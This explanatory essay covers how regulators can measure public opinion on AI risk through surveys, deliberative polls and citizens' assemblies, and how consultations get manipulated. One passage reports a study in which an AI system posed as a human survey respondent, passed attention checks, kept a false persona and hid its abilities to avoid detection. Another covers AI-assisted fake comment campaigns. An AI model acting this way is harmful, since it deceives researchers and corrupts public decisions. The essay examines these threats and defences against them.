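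Questions about trade-offs reveal more about people's values, but the answers depend on the options offered. Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reports that 36% of Australians chose strict AI rules when they could also choose balanced or minimal ones, but 69% did when they had only two options. Support for strict rules had risen since August 2025 in both formats, by eight and five percentage points, so the upward trend is more believable than either percentage. SARA's finding that 72% preferred managing risks to driving innovation also came from a question with two options.

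Answers to conditional questions, such as "If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, would you grant the licence?", are probably the most useful to a regulator. Other people estimate the risk, and residents say whether they would accept it. Residents may still ignore or disbelieve the number, so the regulator should test whether they do.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
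| Vary the format | Give random groups percentages or "X in 10,000" | The groups give very different answers |
| Repeat the question | Ask the same people again some weeks later | Many people change sides without a reason |
| Vary the number | Tell random groups that a delay would cut the risk to 0.5% or to 4% | Support is the same for both |
| Add an invented risk | Include an AI failure that doesn't exist, and tell people afterwards | People rate it like the real ones |
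| Add known risks | Ask about deaths from lightning or stings | Answers are wildly wrong in that format |

A regulator can combine the first two checks. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people some of the same forecasting questions in the first and fifth surveys of a series, but switched the format. In one format, people give the chance that a quantity will pass a given value, and in the other, they give the value it has a given chance of passing. The questions were about ordinary quantities, but the design would also suit questions about AI.

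In the licensing case, the regulator could randomly assign residents to three groups and tell the first that the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 100 in 10,000, the second that it is 10 in 10,000, and the third that it is 1 in 10,000. Using the same denominator avoids a common source of confusion. If approval rises from 20% in the first group to 70% in the third, residents are weighing the risk, and their answers help show how much of it they would tolerate. If approval is 45% in all three groups, residents are probably judging the company, or AI in general, and the regulator should ask for their reasons before inferring any limit on the risk they would accept.

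## What changes when lay people get information and time

Residents in that experiment would still be answering a question they first saw a minute earlier. The regulator could instead give them a weekend, a balanced briefing and a chance to question specialists, and then ask again. This method, called a deliberative poll, aims to estimate what people would think if they knew more and had talked it over. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing it in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Organisers have since held more than 150 in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

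### The seven steps

Meta used the method in October 2023 to ask how AI chatbots should behave. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford directed the design. Most of the figures below come from *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

1. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population. This corrects for self-selection, which lets the keenest people dominate an open consultation. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 5,476 were interested and 1,545 eventually took part. YouGov drew them from panels that people choose to join, so the sample was not strictly random.
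2. Everyone answers a survey before getting any information. Otherwise the organisers would have to rely on what participants remember of their earlier opinions.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. It is a remedy for ignorance, and an advisory committee checks it for bias. Meta's participants considered 38 proposals.
4. Participants talk in small groups. Most people have little reason to study a policy when their one vote is unlikely to change it, and many hear mainly from friends who agree with them. A discussion with strangers helps with both problems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* counts 166 groups of about ten, which met by video. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members.
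5. The groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another. A group can't settle a technical dispute by itself, and a single expert could steer it. Seeing experts answer each other's objections also gives novices some of the evidence Goldman recommended.
6. Everyone answers the first survey again, individually. Nobody has to agree on a verdict, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group.
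7. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. Its answers show how far opinion would have moved anyway, because of the news or because the first survey made people think.

The effect of the event is a difference between two differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If approval of a licence rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 41% to 49% among controls, the event accounts for 7 points of the participants' 15-point rise.

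Comparing the two groups works only if they would have changed in the same way without deliberation. In Meta's forum, 74% of the people assigned to the control group completed the second survey, but only 39% of those invited to deliberate took part. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a survey. Matching the groups on age and education would not remove that difference.

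An ordinary control group doesn't show which step changed people's minds. In a 2023 poll of more than 700 Californians, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups and gave only one of them the video briefing, so comparing the two isolates the video's effect. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a small citizens' jury on a road through Australian rainforest and found that jurors' views changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. If that is common, a mistake or omission in the briefing could affect participants' views more than anything they say to each other.

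### Two decisions about electricity

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls after state regulators told them to consult customers about future supply. Each poll brought together roughly 200 customers for a weekend. According to Fishkin, the average share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and the share willing to pay for energy conservation rose from 43% to 73%.

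Renewable energy nevertheless became less popular as a first choice. In the first poll, for Central Power and Light, the share of participants who put it first fell from 67% to 16%, while the share choosing conservation rose from 11% to 46%. They had probably learned that using less electricity was often cheaper than generating more. Texas later became the leading American state for wind power. Fishkin gives the polls some of the credit, though subsidies and the state's windy conditions must also have helped.

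A South Korean case is closer to AI because people dread nuclear accidents and depend on models to know how likely one is. In 2017 the government paused work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a mini-public whether to finish them. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500, of whom 471 completed the process, including a three-day meeting in October.

| Opinion on the reactors | First survey | Final survey |
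|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 0% |

The government resumed construction. The 23-point rise in support seems to have come largely from undecided participants, who split in much the same way as everyone else. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57% already favoured resuming (36.6 ÷ 64.2). Some participants may have changed sides in each direction, which these totals would not show.

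About 53% of participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Many of them must have wanted to finish these two reactors and build fewer later, a position that a yes-or-no poll on Shin-Kori could not have recorded.

### What moved in the AI polls

Meta's forums covered chatbots in 2023, AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) in 2024 and AI glasses in 2025. In all ten national samples, more participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The increase ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 12 points in Turkey. In the United States it was 5 points in 2023 and 9 points in 2025.

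The November 2025 forum on AI glasses included 319 Americans. The table's last column leaves out people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer.

| Proposal | Support, before and after | No opinion, before and after | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users should control when the glasses process and capture | 72.5%, 85.5% | 10.0%, 1.9% | 81%, 87% |
| The glasses should always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2%, 16.0% | 13.3%, 3.9% | 21%, 17% |
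| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules | 62.7%, 80.4% | 6.7%, 1.7% | 67%, 82% |
| People should decide for themselves in public places | 59.2%, 67.9% | 10.7%, 1.7% | 66%, 69% |
| There should be no rules for public places | 35.8%, 24.3% | 8.3%, 0.4% | 39%, 24% |

Support for letting people decide for themselves in public rose by almost 9 points, but as with Shin-Kori, most of the increase came from people who started without an opinion. The average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.1 out of 10, a change that chance could easily explain. Views on workplace rules changed much more. Participants who spoke about schools worried that students would use the glasses to cheat.

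Even the larger shifts need some caution. The lab's report shows that the control group and the participants held similar views beforehand, but it does not give the control group's later answers, so readers can't subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

In the same month, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in the Industry-Wide Forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but by asking about it instead of guessing from their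 language or location. A developer can learn from conditional answers like these which safeguard might change people's minds, but not from a simple approval rating.

A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulated algorithms that help make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the workplace, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of AI companies among the topics. The poll sampled 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With 52 people, chance alone could shift a percentage by about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points for 202 people, so the Colorado sample could reveal only large differences.

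Colorado has since replaced the law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the original covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, while the new one covers automated systems that process personal data and "materially influence" such a decision. Participants' views on a landlord using an algorithm probably still apply, but their views on exactly which systems the law should cover may not, because they were considering the original text.

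### Assemblies that write their own recommendations

The statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses for a citizens' assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered a survey and 177 of them offered to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population. About 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 37.5% of the final group.

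The 40 participants heard from specialists and politicians, chose five issues and agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person, an idea few survey designers would have thought of. But the list doesn't show how many of the 40 supported each proposal, or whether anyone's opinion had changed. An exit survey found that participants had become more favourable towards AI on average, but there was no control group.

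The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the Scottish event, a one-day discussion among 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The participants were stakeholders, many with relevant expertise, rather than a random sample, so what they agreed on may differ from what a typical Scottish resident would conclude. They recommended, among other things, that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with members chosen at random.

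### How often catastrophe came up

Few of these events dealt with the risks that residents are least able to judge for themselves. The table also includes two from 2023: an American assembly on "high-risk" AI, whose results Brookings helped launch, and an online exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit.

| Event | Participants | Closest it came to catastrophic or long-term risk |
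|---|---|---|
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | None of its 12 topics |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 Americans | Rules for glasses in ten years' time |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | High-risk medical and financial tasks |
| Poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025 | 254 | Decisions about jobs, health care and housing |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 | Uses such as health care and face recognition |
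| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | A question in the survey beforehand |
| Edinburgh stakeholder assembly | 99 | Long-term planning of AI infrastructure |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 | 10 of 136 statements, on risks such as AI "taking over" |

The ten-year question about glasses made little difference, as 83% still wanted users to have control. People were also imagining a product, which is much easier to picture than a society that has slowly handed its decisions to AI.

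In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. In its opening message, the assembly asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of its 20 proposals dealt specifically with AI escaping human control. Participants may have thought this less urgent than cybercrime, or may not have known what to propose. The specialist's introductory talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, and open models.

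Organisers may also think experts should handle such risks. Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, says the public should set values and priorities, but *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) leaves matters "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. Choosing an assembly's questions is a separate problem, but residents can't express a view on a catastrophe that nobody mentions to them.

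The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes a survey that included statements about advanced AI, though participants received no briefing and were not surveyed again. They saw two statements at a time about making AI safe and chose the more important one. The statements about advanced AI ranked sixth of 15 categories, and third among the types of risk, behind misuse and unreliable performance. But a statement that AI models were dangerous and needed regulating like nuclear weapons came third from last. Some people may have rejected the comparison without thinking the danger small. Moderators also removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, because they could not act on it, so anyone who thought the whole risk unacceptable could not vote for that option.

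Figures on extinction risk from before and after discussion exist for only one event, which was not a deliberative poll. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event.

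The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another's. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

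The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the only specialist on stage held a strong view. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. Kahneman and Klein's warning applies here because an hour of argument gives people no feedback on whether their new estimate is better.

### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most members start out mildly opposed to a technology, most of the arguments they hear will be against it. Members who want the others' approval may also adopt a slightly stronger version of the shared view. If this happens, a weekend of discussion would exaggerate residents' first impressions rather than improve them.

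In 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie put about 60 people into ten small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Half the groups were in liberal Boulder and half in conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group agreed more with one another.

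Defenders of deliberative polling reply that these groups were like-minded by design and had no balanced briefing or expert panel. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of small group and issue. They found no routine or strong polarization, and a faint tendency towards moderation. Fishkin has an obvious interest in that result, but Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues (2015) also found that like-minded groups in Finland did not become more extreme when they discussed immigration with a moderator and discussion rules.

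The American results on AI glasses at first seem to support Sunstein. Participants rated 27 proposals about what the glasses should capture and who should decide on their use, and the average rating changed by a statistically significant amount for 12 of them. Ten of those 12 averages moved away from the midpoint of the scale, in the direction participants already leaned.

However, good arguments could produce the same pattern. Suppose one small group starts with an average of 4 out of 10 and another with 6. If the first falls to 3 and the second rises to 7, discussion has polarized them. If both fall to 3, they have more likely responded to something they all heard, such as a point about the privacy of bystanders. The lab's averages combine all the groups, so we can't tell from them which of these happened. In the 2023 forum, the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer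 together, the opposite of polarization between them.

Random mixing also protects less against polarization when most of the population leans the same way. If 80% of residents initially oppose a licence, about 97% of ten-person groups will have a majority opposed to it. The briefing and the experts would then have to supply most of the arguments for the licence.

### What participants learn, and for how long

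The forum on AI glasses included a short quiz before and after.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants learned AI vocabulary much better than they learned how AI works. That may not matter for deciding whether strangers should be allowed to record you with smart glasses, which requires little knowledge of how developers train a model, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a safety test is convincing. After a similar weekend, most residents would probably still have to rely on a specialist's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

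Five multiple-choice questions also can't show whether someone understood the best argument against their own view, which is closer to what deliberation is for. There is some evidence that learning affects opinions. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell studied the 1994 British poll on crime and found more sign that participants changed their views because of what they learned than because of pressure from their small group.

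People may later forget what they learned or return to their old opinions. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues followed up more than 500 Americans who had deliberated in 2019. About a year later, the participants voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attributed to greater political engagement. That engagement could last even if participants' opinions about a policy did not.

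How much fading matters depends on what the regulator wants. A poll can still show what informed residents would accept even if they later forget the briefing, just as a jury's verdict stands after the jurors have forgotten the evidence. But a regulator who hopes residents will keep supporting the decision needs opinions that last. The rest of the public has not deliberated, and its mood can change quickly. Among Americans arriving at Meta's forums, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. That fall was larger than the rise during either forum.

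### Who chooses the questions

Companies have sponsored much of this work. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects* discusses projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the agenda for the Industry-Wide Forum came from questions that AI companies were already considering. Participants could choose between forms of control over AI glasses, but none of the 27 proposals on the glasses let them say that companies should not sell the product.

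The usual safeguard is an advisory committee that includes outsiders. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a balanced briefing can address a narrow question.

Another remedy is to let participants add to the agenda. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements, but these included all of the five most popular. The organisers, who wrote the other 92, had missed what participants most wanted to say, or at least how they wanted to say it. One of the five said only that AI should help people and not hurt them, which few people would oppose. The Swiss participants chose their own issues and still made no proposal about AI escaping human control, so letting participants set the agenda may not be enough to bring up a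 risk they can't see. Organisers would have to include the risk in the briefing and find specialists who disagree about it.

In the licensing case, the regulator could combine the deliberative poll with the earlier test, in which three random groups of residents consider a catastrophe risk of 100, 10 or 1 in 10,000. Each resident would answer the same question before and after the weekend. Suppose approval starts at 45% in all three groups, then falls to 25% in the group considering the highest risk, stays at 45% in the middle group and rises to 65% in the group considering the lowest. Average approval would still be 45%, but residents would have started to take the probability into account. The regulator would need about 600 participants, because even with 200 in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 10 points between two groups.

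## How a consultation can be manipulated

If residents' answers can affect whether a company gets its licence, the company and its opponents both have a reason to influence those answers. They can try to affect who appears to be speaking, who takes part, what participants hear, or what officials do with the results. Some of these distortions also occur unintentionally.

Consultations about risks people can't perceive are especially vulnerable to manipulation. People under a flight path can check an airline's claim that its new jets are quiet by listening, but they can't check a claim that an AI system is safe, or that it will probably kill them, against anything they have experienced. Organisers also find it harder to notice false answers. Ten thousand noise complaints from streets far from any airport would look strange, but median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have ranged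 from 1 in 30 million to 70% in surveys of real people, so almost any invented figure could look genuine.

### Emails in other people's names

In June 2025 Southern California's air regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

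Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 people named as senders of emails to the agency. Five replied, of whom two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. The share of the 172 emails that were false could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to about 99%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had sent theirs. The five replies don't narrow that range much, since people whose names were used without their knowledge may be more likely to reply than people who agreed to send a message and forgot about it. Staff had other reasons for suspicion. Several messages came from the same address under different names, and one thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

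CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. He also says the company contacted more than half a million people. If 4% responded, that would account for 20,000 emails, so the number alone doesn't show that the campaign was fake.

The vote does not show that the campaign worked, either. Klink says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. But even a small influence could have mattered, since one member changing sides would have produced a 6–6 tie. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes calls for an official investigation, which could obtain the company's records. Investigators would learn more from those records than from messaging the named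 senders again.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments on air-quality rules that carried their names. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company funded a group campaigning against the rules. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving many apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

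The largest known case did not need modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on the repeal were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for 8.5 million of the fake comments, though investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). On the other side, one person submitted more than seven million comments supporting net neutrality under false identities.

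*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) separates three things that such cases tend to mix:

- A *mass comment* is one of many near-identical messages in an organised campaign. The people who send them may be entirely sincere.
- A *computer-generated comment* is one that software wrote.
- A *malattributed comment* carries the name of someone who did not send it.

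The article concludes that none of the three amounted to a crisis for US rulemaking and finds no evidence of widespread harm. That is plausible where officials read comments for their arguments, because a million copies of an argument add nothing to it. The conclusion is less reassuring where elected board members take the number of emails as a sign of what voters want. The article appeared before ChatGPT made it easy to write thousands of different letters.

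Some consultations still receive few AI-written comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI detector classified 131 of 144 comments in two technical proceedings as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and these proceedings mainly drew companies and trade groups, which had little reason to fake large numbers of commenters. The institute also had an AI write the post announcing these results, but this deceived nobody because it disclosed the AI's role and named the people responsible.

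Whether a real person agreed to send a comment matters more to a regulator than whether AI wrote it. A California State Assembly analysis notes that AI can help people, including those with disabilities, draft comments they would struggle to write alone. A resident who uses a chatbot to explain her objection to a licence is still taking part in the consultation. She is not taking part if a campaign puts her name on a letter without asking her, even if a human wrote it.

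### AI that answers surveys

Relying on an online survey instead of open comments may not prevent manipulation. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI system could pass as a person answering an online questionnaire. The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also kept its answers consistent with the age, education and income it had been assigned, and declined most tasks too hard for a typical person, since completing them would have exposed it.

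Westwood then calculated how many false answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough. A small number of false answers can reverse any close result. For example, if 735 residents support a licence and 765 oppose it, adding 31 false supporters would reverse the majority.

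These results show that manipulation is possible but don't measure how often it happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. At a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses, but those answers were so poor that the researchers suspected older, cruder bots. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which in a test correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check the detector because Prolific has not released it.

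Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that passing a single questionnaire is much easier than staying undetected in a panel that tracks its members' identities and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their distinction is still a good one, since Westwood did not test whether the AI could join and remain in a managed panel.

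A survey can limit the damage from false respondents by giving different groups different risk figures. In the earlier test, approval of the licence was 20% among residents given the highest risk and 70% among those given the lowest. If each group has 200 people and someone adds 20 false respondents to each, all of whom refuse the licence, approval falls to 18% and 64%. The difference between the groups shrinks only from 50 points to about 45, so the regulator can still see that residents are taking the risk into account. The protection is incomplete because Westwood found that the AI could often guess a study's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it.

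### Identity checks and the US bill

Organisers can best guard against false respondents by choosing whom to ask. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by sampling home addresses are probably immune, because an attacker can't volunteer for them. Anyone can respond to an open consultation, so its organisers must check people's identities some other way.

In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler warns that intrusive checks on commenters may put people off, and suggests asking for something small, such as a postcode. That wouldn't stop a determined campaign, which could look postcodes up. Stricter checks could silence people with useful evidence about AI, such as an employee who has seen a company hide a failed safety test and may speak only anonymously. In a 2024 US consultation on openly available AI models, 81 of the 241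 individuals who commented did not give their names. A regulator could let a separate body confirm each person's identity and then publish the comment without a name. This would protect most people who need anonymity, if they trusted that body.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Higgins of Louisiana introduced in June, would require federal agencies to:

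- check, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment
- label mass comments, with the option of publishing one example and the number received
- adopt a policy on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments

Congress's auditors would also have to report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are. The bill would not change how much weight agencies give to mass comments, and it describes them as a vital part of the process.

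Publishing one example with a count is sensible because it shows officials both the argument and the size of the campaign. But the main check targets the wrong problem, because a person who submits a thousand letters in other people's names would pass it. That kind of impersonation troubled the net neutrality consultation. A simple addition would be to email each named sender a copy of the letter and a way to disown it. The bill also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the vote in Southern California. A California bill, SB 1159, would make clear that AI systems are not "members of the public" with a right to comment, but it would not by itself identify which comments came from them.

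### Who turns up when anyone can

A consultation can mislead even when every participant is real and honest. In the summer of 2003 the British government held *GM Nation?*, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. The debate included several hundred open meetings, and people returned 36,557 feedback forms. Immediately afterwards the polling firm MORI put similar questions to 1,363 people chosen to represent the public.

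The table compares the forms with the survey results in Ipsos' *GM Food*. The information on the forms comes from the official report, as reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003).

| Opinion | Feedback forms | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
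| GM could benefit consumers (on the forms, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| Opposed (on the forms, to ever growing GM crops in Britain; in the survey, to GM food) | 54% | 36% |

The forms were a fairly good guide to how many people worried about the unknown effects of GM food, but a very poor guide to how many saw any benefit in it. The survey also found that 39% neither supported nor opposed GM food, and people with no firm view have little reason to spend an evening at a meeting.

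An organised campaign doesn't seem to have caused this. The official report examined 200 of the written answers and found only three that repeated the same list of questions. The skew in the forms came from who cared enough to reply. Giving more weight to underrepresented ages or regions could not have corrected it, because every group that returned forms was broadly negative.

The organisers had a possible answer to this, because they had also recruited ten small groups of people with little previous involvement, which met twice, two weeks apart. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* explains that these participants' attitudes hardened as they learned more, so the people who filled in forms may already have held the views that others would reach if they thought about it. But the recruited groups still differed from the people who filled in forms at the end. They wanted to delay GM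 crops rather than ban them, and had become more convinced of the medical benefits as well as more worried about the risks. Ten groups are also too few to give reliable percentages, so we can't tell from them how far the rest of the public would have moved.

According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), the independent evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested, but that concern about the risks really was widespread. A minister would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the whole debate as the work of activists, or to report that most of the country wanted a ban.

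*Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) recommends adding a representative survey whenever an important aim is to measure what the wider public thinks. Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, had already called it a mistake to confuse stakeholders with the public (*Perceptions and Public Policy*, 2004). Campaigners and biotechnology companies both had a right to be heard about GM crops, but neither could speak for the 39%.

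Random selection makes it much harder for a small group to dominate a consultation. Suppose a country has a million adults, and 2,000 of them belong to a campaign. If half the members and 500 other people answer an open consultation, the campaign supplies two-thirds of the responses, even though its members are only 0.2% of adults. Among 1,000 adults drawn at random, about two would be members. Keen campaigners are more likely than others to accept an invitation to take part, but even if members were ten times as likely to accept, they would make up only about 2% of participants.

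Random selection will probably miss the few people who know something important, such as an engineer who once worked on the system, but an open consultation can still find them. A regulator can run both, using the open consultation to collect evidence and arguments and the random sample to learn how many people hold each view.

### A talk that moved newcomers most

Random selection doesn't help if participants then hear a misleading account. Nate Soares's March 2026 talk at Harvard on AI extinction risk shows how much one speaker can change opinions. Kestin and Soares compared answers from 89 people, about half of the audience.

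| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the talk, people's estimates had little to do with how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates.

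One explanation for this is that newcomers had heard the fewest arguments, so the talk gave them the most new information, and a reasonable person changes their mind more when more of the evidence is new. The other is that newcomers were the least able to notice weak points, so they accepted claims that a specialist would have questioned. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But people who have accepted a bad argument also tend to feel more confident, so the added confidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

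Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study, and would presumably be pleased to find that the talk worked. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but not evidence that the talk was manipulative. The audience could tell what Soares would argue from the title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin raised counterarguments, and the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience heard one perspective and may have felt pressure to agree.

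### Telling persuasion from manipulation

A good test of manipulation is whether a message would still persuade people if they knew who was behind it, what it left out, and how a well-informed opponent would reply. A large change of opinion doesn't by itself show manipulation, because changing people's minds is the point of giving them information.

An organiser can test by experiment whether a campaign video persuaded people or relied on their not knowing relevant facts. Suppose the video reduces approval of a licence from 45% to 25%. The organiser shows it to another random group, along with who paid for it, how common the events in it are, and the other side's best reply. If approval in that group is 28%, most of the effect remains and the video mainly persuaded people. If approval is 43%, the video worked mostly because viewers lacked those facts.

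The test has limits. People may reject a sound argument just because they dislike whoever paid for it, so the organiser should add the three kinds of information separately. An honest argument can also pass the test and still be wrong, because the test only shows whether a message relies on ignorance and can't establish whether an AI system is dangerous.

The Harvard talk probably does fairly well by this standard, since the audience knew Soares's position and heard some replies, though these came from a physicist rather than a specialist who disagreed. The Southern California emails would do badly if many of the named senders had not agreed to them, because board members would have ignored a letter if they had known that its named sender never wrote it.

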